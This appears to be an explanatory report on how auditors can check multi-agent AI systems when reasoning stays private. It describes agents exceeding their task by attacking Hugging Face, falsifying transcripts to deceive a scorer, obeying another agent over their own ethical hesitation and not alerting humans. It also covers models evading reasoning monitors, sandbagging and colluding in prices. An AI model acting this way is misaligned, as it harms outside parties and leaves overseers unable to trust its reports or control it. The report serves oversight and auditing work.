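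At the time, OpenAI found this reassuring but cautioned that writing in lower case is only a stand-in for hiding a motive. A model might be able to do one but not the other. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between controllability and monitorability across 12 models varied with both the instruction and the evaluation. A low controllability score is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is reliable on any particular question.

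### Prices that changed while the reasoning did not

Reasoning text can also fail to reflect behaviour without the model deliberately rewriting it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested this in a simulated market where two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices over 300 rounds. Under full competition the price would be $1.473, and if the two sellers acted as a monopoly it would be $1.925. The paper measures collusion by profit gain:

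profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competition gives 0 and full collusion gives 1. When the only instruction was to maximise profit, the agents averaged 0.442.

The researchers then changed the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. They compared this activity at moments that led towards collusion with moments that led towards competition, and used the difference as a "steering vector", a set of numbers to add to the network's activity as it generates text. Steering one way lowered the profit gain to 0.013, and steering the other way raised it to 0.781. A language model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout, and a panel of seven different judges also failed to track the change.

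The paper concludes that the reasoning was never a reliable indicator of what drove the prices. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because the gap between reasoning and behaviour appeared in a small model after researchers had altered its internal activity. The result shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often it does in an unaltered model. One comparison without that alteration also suggests a gap. Agents with a hint to collude did so significantly more when told that their thoughts would be monitored, with no noticeable change in how collusive their reasoning looked.

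The judges might also have found more if they had been asked a different question. In the network layer where steering worked best, its strength did not correlate significantly with how collusive the reasoning seemed, but it did with a measure of whether the reasoning favoured higher prices (0.771, *p* = 0.042). The researchers calculated a dozen correlations of this kind, so one result at that level could be due to chance. Explicit instructions to collude did change the content of the reasoning significantly.

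In this market, the agents' actions were better evidence than their reasoning. An auditor who knew the competitive price could have seen that the agents were charging more, but few auditors of real markets know that price.

### Looped models

How much reasoning a model has to write down also depends on its design. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped model passes it through the same layers several times, so it can work out more before it writes the next token.

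Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether this makes the written reasoning less informative. They gave the model the correct answer as a user's guess, and a monitor checked whether the reasoning acknowledged using it. In a stress test, they also told the model not to reveal that the guess had influenced it. The table gives the monitorability scores in the stress test for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model whose number of loops they could vary.

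| Type of question | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Monitorability did not fall consistently on five other tasks. Shorter reasoning alone does not explain the drop, because changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability.

The model's reasoning on one logic puzzle changed with the number of loops. With four loops, the reasoning contained 22 passages connected with the user's guess, and the model openly treated the guess as its target. With six loops, it contained 6 such passages, and the model used the guess to check its own work. With eight loops, it contained none, although the model gave the same assignment of chapters to students.

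A looped design doesn't by itself make a model hard to monitor. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its layers twice, averaged 78.8 per cent in the same stress test, compared with 66.2 to 79.3 per cent for six ordinary models. That comparison is less controlled, since the models also differ in training and ability. All the looped models tested were small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

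### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

The strongest reason for caution comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which states that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

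Controllability rose sharply with Astra. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the model followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI's earlier reassurance that controllability was low no longer applies to its leading model.

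The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for Sol, so Astra was harder to monitor even when the monitors could read everything. Since the comparison covers similar lengths of output, shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

Financial Express reports that in some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote no reasoning and only called tools. A monitor with access to the reasoning would have had nothing extra to read in those runs. A traffic auditor with an accurate usage record for that agent would at least see a reasoning count of zero.

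OpenAI qualified its findings. They came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and in its wider tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed inside innocent-looking reasoning, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. On 9 September, it added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

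Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure why monitorability fell. Wang and colleagues mention speculation that Astra is a looped model, and the possibility that more capable models need to write less. OpenAI has since studied the decline from GPT-5 to Astra and, according to the business publication Inc. Russia, attributes it to a combination of growing capability, design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing costs. The publication also reports that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

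For a firm, this makes a clean report less reassuring even when the auditor can read everything. In the invented example, if the detection rate of the monitor that reads the reasoning fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the risk after a clean report would rise from 0.21 to 0.61 per cent. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, its clean reports would be no more reassuring than if it could not read the reasoning.

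The newer GPT-6.2 Astra seems to continue the trend. OpenAI's safety overview, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. According to thezvi, monitors can still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts when they see both reasoning and actions. The overview also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. When agents' messages omit these obstacles, a traffic auditor may have to find them in the tool logs.

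## What messages and reasoning each revealed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym, some of which were impossible. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score their tasks.

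Most of the evidence on misconduct so far comes from experiments designed to produce it, but nobody asked for the Hugging Face attack. Three outside investigators could read both the agents' messages and their reasoning. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

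### Which record supports which finding

The investigators had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contains one agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The table separates the reasoning from the tool calls and results, which a traffic auditor may be able to see in tool logs.

| Finding | Record | How the investigators reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | Messages | They reduced 1.2 million raw entries to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with a few thousand items left unsorted |
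| Traffic peaked on 11 July | Messages | The times are approximate |
| Agents asked questions, shared ideas and reported results | Messages | Fixed rules sorted the messages by their wording |
| One coordinator sent about 10% of assignments while active | Mainly messages | They call the figure uncertain; it fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July |
| About 1,200 agents took part | Both | The figure matches the 1,196 transcripts that mention the board; tracing messages to transcripts helped confirm who was who |
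| By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of traffic concerned the attack | Both | Models used context from the transcripts to sort messages by project |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts: actions and reasoning | A model searched every transcript |
| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Reasoning | A model checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts |
| Most joined to learn about the scorer | Reasoning | A model labelled the motives of 100 agents |
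| Agents thought a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating | Both | Agents discussed this on the board and in their reasoning |
| No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it | Transcripts: actions and reasoning | A model searched every transcript |
| Agents falsified about 7% of transcripts in places | Transcripts: actions and reasoning | A search found at least 96 cases and missed some others |

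The messages alone showed how much the agents communicated, roughly when, and much of what they said. They were less reliable evidence of who took part, because any agent could post under any name, and one admitted using another's by mistake. The investigators were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent, but became more confident once they could trace messages to transcripts.

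An auditor who reads every message might still not understand them all. METR found some very terse messages hard to follow without context, but other agents often understood them, possibly because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks.

The messages also helped the investigators test whether they had enough transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators tried to trace messages to their authors, they found that many authors were missing from this set. OpenAI estimated from its own check that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied the 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board, some of which were already in the first set. In the next test, which used 100 random messages, a model found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

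Two of those six came from periods missing from the sending agent's transcript, so they preserved evidence of activity that the transcript had lost. The agent had noted in its reasoning that it could see messages it didn't remember sending.

### Organisation and motives

In their messages, agents assigned work, claimed ownership of shared resources, set deadlines and asked each other to hold off or stop. An auditor could have used these messages to identify who gave many of the instructions.

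It would have been natural to conclude that the coordinators had recruited most of the attackers, but the reasoning suggests otherwise. The investigators had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
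| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A direct assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap between 97 and 25 percent is large enough that a fair number of labelling errors wouldn't close it.

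OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it shouldn't cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. An auditor who read only the messages would have seen an instruction and an agent that followed it, but not that the agent had recognised the problem and then accepted another agent's word as permission.

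Some agents objected in their messages. One asked the board for consent before emailing the owner of a dataset, and another vetoed the email. A third declined in a post to take part in one form of the attack, calling it unethical and outside the task. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

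The agents' messages and reasoning both showed that they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. Many already had the answer they needed but thought it wouldn't count. OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores. An auditor could have found the belief in either record but would have needed OpenAI to explain that it was false.

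### Channels that nobody had listed

OpenAI had not given these agents any way to communicate, so a traffic audit limited to authorised channels would have found no messages.

Some staff had already seen signs of such a channel. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the responders linked the activity to agents using an improvised board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this alert among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for responding to a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

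While dealing with that incident, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and erased the board's messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. By 8 July, agents had set up new boards, which they used to coordinate the attack.

The investigators' copy of the main board was incomplete. Agents had also used another board, starting about five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication that passed through the affected service. METR thought this plausible but didn't examine it carefully. Its searches of the transcripts also suggested that channels elsewhere carried only a small share of the traffic. A traffic auditor, who couldn't search the reasoning for mentions of other channels, would have had to look for them in tool logs and network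 records.

### Records that the agents falsified

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool records that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators expect the true number to be somewhat higher because their search missed some known cases, and they can't rule out subtler falsification. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

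In the supplier run, the auditor caught a worker's false claim by checking the worker's tool log. If the worker had been able to alter that log, a match between its message and the log would have proved much less. A log from a system the agents can't access is better evidence.

OpenAI used outside evidence to connect its agents to the attack. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its security incident. It had also seen the address of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation. The two companies' records supported each other, so the connection did not depend on trusting an agent's account.

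The agents were much less inclined to falsify their reasoning. A search of every transcript found no evidence that they planned to manipulate it to fool the scorer, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on reasoning may have contributed. The reasoning in this incident may therefore have been more trustworthy than parts of the tool log. This may not hold for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can control its reasoning much better.

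The two reports appear to conflict on what this tampering affected. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, while METR found falsified tool results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a different log, but neither report explains the difference. Because METR gives specific examples, an auditor should assume that an agent's transcript can contain false tool records.

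### The monitors that didn't run

Before the incident, OpenAI used other models to monitor the reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI confirms that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It also claims that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

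The breach began early on 11 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover the agents' role didn't come until 19 July. An alert more than a day before the breach would have come about nine days sooner.

The claim is plausible because agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they had found. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But OpenAI was testing its own system, and had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at detecting these kinds of behaviour. It doesn't report how many false alarms the system would have raised, and the outside investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

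Küsters's broader objection in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* is that detecting misconduct in one agent's record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of records. Staff can also receive a warning and leave the evaluation running, as they did after the alert on 27 June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

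Monitoring the messages might also have given an early warning. In the three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, and agents were soon discussing ways to cheat. But staff would have had to know about the board to monitor it, whereas monitoring the reasoning could have revealed that it existed.

Usage records would have been a weaker clue. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had harder tasks and used more reasoning tokens, but agents that worked longer also had more time to come across it.

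### Limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. They say the report notes every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge making some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI.

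Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, though about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but isn't confident it would have detected them.

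These problems affect the reported motives more than the message count. The count comes from fixed rules that someone else could rerun on the same data. The reported motives come from a model's interpretation of other models' reasoning, so they are plausible but not established.

OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators didn't examine the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or assess whether the misconduct was part of a wider pattern.

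## Getting better evidence when the reasoning stays private

The Hugging Face investigators could read the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI agreed to show it to them after the attack. Most auditors will have to work without it. Several arrangements give auditors better evidence than ordinary messages and usage records without releasing the reasoning, and some of them require very few resources.

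### The dispute over access

Providers worry about copying, since a competitor could train its own model on the reasoning.

Private data is another concern, because an agent's reasoning can repeat a password or a customer's details that it found in a file. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists limiting leaks of sensitive reasoning as one purpose of summaries. Protecting this data is a better reason to withhold reasoning from outsiders than from the customer, who often supplied the data.

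Showing reasoning to users could also make it less honest. Korbak and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, describe how this might happen. If users could see and report alarming passages, the developer would face legal and reputational risks, which would put pressure on it to train the reasoning to "look safe". The model might then behave as before but write more acceptable reasoning. The pressure could also be indirect. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, it may affect the ratings that developers use in training. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation for or against showing reasoning to users.

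Auditors object that they can't judge conduct or charges from records the provider selects. In the Hugging Face case, investigators compared OpenAI's first set of transcripts with the messages and found that the set was incomplete. Auditors face the same difficulty with usage records.

METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It asks for complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

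The providers' objections apply mainly to publishing the reasoning, and much less to letting an auditor read it under a confidentiality agreement.

### Seven intermediate arrangements

| Arrangement | What an auditor can conclude | Whom the auditor has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning summaries | What the summary reports, but little from what it omits | The provider and the model that writes the summary | Low |
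| Readable audit copies of messages | What the agents told each other | Whoever makes the copy | Storage, and secrets that may end up in the log |
| Messages that state grounds and uncertainty | Whether the evidence supports a claim | Nobody, for grounds the auditor can check | About 3 per cent in example A |
| Monitoring by the provider, with reported results | Whether the provider's monitor raised an alarm | The provider, for the monitor and the report | Computing, and less privacy for customers |
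| Sealed reasoning, opened after an incident | What the agent wrote before it acted | The provider, to keep the text or the key | Storage, and an agreement on when to open it |
| On-site inspection | Much of what happened, and some likely reasons | The provider, to show everything relevant | Days to months of expert work |
| Open-weight models | What the agent wrote in every run | The firm's own logging | Hardware, and possibly worse results |

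### Summaries and audit copies

According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a cheaper model typically writes the summary, and the hidden reasoning of the Claude models tested was about five times as long as the summary. The difference in length doesn't show what the summaries left out. The missing text could be mostly repetition, or it could include a sentence in which an agent realises that it lacks permission. A better test would measure how often summaries keep sentences like that.

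An auditor can still check the steps that a summary reports. *When the Chain Breaks* describes a tool for finding reasoning errors that also works on long summaries, though in less detail.

Firms should make a trial call before settling for a summary, because accounts differ on what providers return. *Beyond Training* (2026) and *When the Chain Breaks* both list a way to get raw reasoning from Anthropic's API, which conflicts with the reports of summaries and encrypted text. *Beyond Training* also reports that Google's Vertex AI shows full reasoning in its console but returns only a cryptographic signature through the API. An auditor could therefore read the reasoning from a console test, but not from agents that call the model through the API.

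A readable copy of a message is usually better evidence than a summary, because it is the text another agent acted on. Some providers may refuse to supply one. According to Vaughan, an OpenAI contributor declined to add audit copies to Codex because the protocol was still under development.

Vaughan points out that a security team can't tell whether one agent has passed a password to another if the messages are encrypted. If the firm keeps readable copies, any password the agents share also ends up in the log, so the firm needs to limit who can open the log and how long it is kept.

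### Messages that state their grounds

A firm can get better evidence from its workers' messages by requiring each worker to name its sources, show its calculations, and list anything it didn't check. In the supplier run, worker 3 would have to write that A costs $46 a unit ($42 + $3 + $1), B $47 and C $50. Worker 2 would have to give the register's entry number for each supplier. It never looked up the third supplier, so it would have to leave that number out or invent one, which the auditor could check.

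Suppose this adds 300 tokens to each worker's message in example A. The three workers write 900 more tokens at $20 per million, and the orchestrator reads them at $4 per million:

900 × ($20 + $4) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0216

That is 3.2 per cent of the run's original cost of $0.6768. The estimate excludes any extra reasoning the workers might do to write their grounds. If each used 360 more reasoning tokens, an increase of 4.5 per cent, the added cost would double.

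Stated grounds let the auditor confirm that A is the cheapest, but they don't prove how worker 3 reached that answer. It could have guessed A and then done the sums to justify the guess. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same problem in written reasoning, where a model can go straight from the prompt to the answer and write a plausible explanation that had no effect on the answer.

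Explanations can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which hints at a particular answer changed what models chose, although their reasoning never mentioned the hints.

Asking for longer explanations may not produce better evidence. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared models' reasoning and found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest reasoning, with a median of 3,818 tokens, but scored 56.9 per cent for faithfulness. GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9 per cent with a median of 951 tokens.

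Rerunning the task with different figures is a better test of how a worker reaches its answers. The firm could raise A's shipping cost from $3 to $8, which would make B the cheapest supplier overall even though A still has the lowest unit price. If worker 3 ranks the suppliers B, C, A in all ten reruns, it is very probably comparing the totals. At example A's prices, ten reruns would cost $1.76, or $0.176 per call. The reruns can show what the worker usually does, but they can't prove what it did in the original run.

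The firm can check a worker's stated confidence by comparing it with results. If a worker reports 90 per cent confidence in each of 100 answers and 30 turn out to be wrong, it is overconfident.

### Monitoring by the provider

A provider that won't show its models' reasoning to auditors could run a monitor over it and report the results. The provider should state which runs the monitor covered, since OpenAI's monitors didn't cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. It should also report the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates.

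With the provider's agreement, an auditor could test the monitor's detection rate without reading any reasoning. The auditor would plant misconduct in 50 runs, without telling the monitoring team which ones, and count how many of them the monitor flagged. If it flagged 40, its detection rate for that kind of misconduct would be about 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89 per cent.

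Having a monitor read all 30,000 reasoning tokens in example A at $4 per million would cost $0.12, or 18 per cent of the run's cost, excluding the monitor's output. A model at a tenth of the price would reduce that to under 2 per cent but might miss more.

A firm can do some monitoring itself. *Running Codex safely* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an AI agent that investigates security alerts by reading the original request, tool activity and results, approval decisions and network decisions. OpenAI doesn't list reasoning among these records. Security staff then review the agent's analysis. Firms that use Codex can export similar logs, but OpenAI gives no figures for the agent's accuracy.

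### Sealed reasoning and inspection

Under a sealed arrangement, the provider keeps the reasoning private unless an agreed event occurs, such as a security breach or a disputed payment. A firm may already have the sealed copy, because some services return encrypted reasoning. Storing it costs little, since the reasoning in example A is about 120 kilobytes of text. It is harder to get the provider to keep the key and commit in advance to using it. An independent expert should supervise the decryption, because the firm can't otherwise tell whether the text it gets matches what it stored.

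Opening reasoning only after incidents will miss misconduct that nobody notices. The contract could therefore also let an auditor open a random sample. If a share *b* of runs is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* runs includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ

If one run in 100 is bad, a sample of 300 runs has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad run, though the auditor still has to recognise it.

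Inspectors working on site can answer wider questions, such as whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

Inspectors must protect what they see. METR (2026) puts hidden reasoning in the third of its four levels of sensitivity, along with the outputs of private models. Inspectors may also have to accept limits on what they can examine and publish, as in the Hugging Face investigation. For METR's earlier report on risks from AI agents, four companies gave METR access to their models' reasoning but could decide which non-public evidence it used, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

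### Open-weight models and activation probes

A firm that runs an open-weight model can save the reasoning from every call and read it without anyone's permission. Hosted services may be enough for some firms, since *When the Chain Breaks* lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as returning raw reasoning through their APIs in March 2026. A firm should test whether the model it chooses does the work well enough.

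Anyone who runs the model can also use activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it writes, instead of the text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can find agents that collude. Its benchmark, NARCBench, dates from April 2026, and the figures here come from a later revision.

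In the training tasks, a committee of four agents votes between two options. There are 50 scenarios, each run with and without colluders, who first agree in a private channel to steer the vote. The researchers trained a probe to separate colluding agents from honest ones, then combined the scores of all four agents. One of their five methods assumes two colluders and compares the two highest scores with the two lowest:

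split = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) ÷ 2 − (*s*₃ + *s*₄) ÷ 2

They then tested the probes on new tasks without retraining them. In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner through a code in ordinary table talk. For each of four open-weight models, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts after seeing examples from the probes' training data and caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

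The probes did much worse on a more varied set of tasks that included sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. The best method for Llama-3.1-70B detected 38 per cent of the collusion when false alarms were limited to 1 per cent. That figure is rough because the set had only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of nearly 3 per cent. In a task where nobody had told the agents to collude, the best method scored 0.73 and three of the five methods were no better than chance.

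In November, Mohsin and Rahman argued that such probes mostly detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to collude. In the NARCBench training tasks, all of the colluders but none of the honest agents had received secret instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions plus a note saying that the agent had decided to refuse.

| Detector | Test | Result |
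|---|---|---|
| Probe built by the NARCBench method | Colluders against refusers | AUROC 0.46 |
| Rebuilt version of another published detector | Share of each group flagged | 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers |
| New probe, with refusers in its training data | Colluders against refusers | AUROC 1.00 |
| The same new probe | The same, with the secret instructions removed from the context | AUROC 0.61 |
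| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | The same, with the instructions removed | AUROC 0.73 |

Removing the instructions also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the drop. On a second task and two other models, the new probe's AUROC fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80, so it detects something besides the instructions. But it also flagged 59 per cent of the runs in which agents had the instructions and never acted on them. This probe caught most of the silent colluders in Mohsin and Rahman's committees, probably largely by detecting which agents had received secret instructions.

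The probe trained on free choices comes closer to detecting a decision, but it caught only 45 per cent of attempts when false alarms were limited to 1 per cent.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The new probe ranked these agents above honestly trained ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its original alarm threshold, it also flagged 21 per cent of the honest runs. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected traces of the training text instead of a goal.

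A probe that detects secret instructions could still help a firm, for example when someone has planted instructions in a web page that an agent reads. But only whoever runs the model can use such a probe, and *Beyond Training* found no vendor that offers activation monitoring through its API.

### What the EU's logging rules may require

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as Vaughan quotes it, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. He writes that the rules apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, that logs must be kept for at least six months, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

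The sentence Vaughan quotes mentions neither reasoning nor messages between agents. He argues that logs must record inputs, outputs and decision points well enough for "full traceability", which would cover an orchestrator's instructions to its workers. But he takes that phrase from a company's guide to the Act, so it is weak support for a legal duty. An encrypted message leaves a record that one agent instructed another, but it is uncertain whether that would be enough.

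Reasoning might count as a record of a decision point, but nothing Vaughan quotes would require a provider to release it. A firm also has to establish whether its system is high-risk, which depends on how the firm uses it. The firm should get legal advice on the Act's full text and meanwhile keep readable messages, which it needs for its own audits anyway.

### The least access that answers each question

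| Audit question | Least access likely to answer it | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave an instruction, and what did it say? | Readable messages with sender and recipient | Whether agents used a channel nobody recorded |
| Did an agent do what it reported? | Messages and tool logs that agents can't alter | Why a false report was false |
| Does the evidence support an answer? | Stated grounds and the original sources | How the agent reached the answer |
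| Does a worker usually compare the figures or guess? | Permission to rerun the task with changed figures | What it did in the original run |
| Does the charge match the reported usage? | Usage records and a dated price list | Whether the reported counts are true |
| Did the model generate the billed tokens? | Attested counts or a cryptographic proof | Whether the task needed so much reasoning |
| Did an agent recognise that an action was forbidden? | Its raw reasoning, which can stay sealed until needed | Whether the reasoning left something out |
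| How common is a known kind of misconduct? | Provider-run monitoring with tested error rates, or a random sample of reasoning | Misconduct that leaves no trace in the reasoning |
| Has an agent received a secret instruction? | Its full input; failing that, an activation probe | With a probe, whether the agent acted on it |
| Did agents secretly agree to collude? | Messages if they discussed it openly; otherwise all channels, reasoning and actions | Often the agreement itself |
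| Did training encourage the behaviour? | On-site inspection, with access to the models and training data | Which of several causes mattered most |
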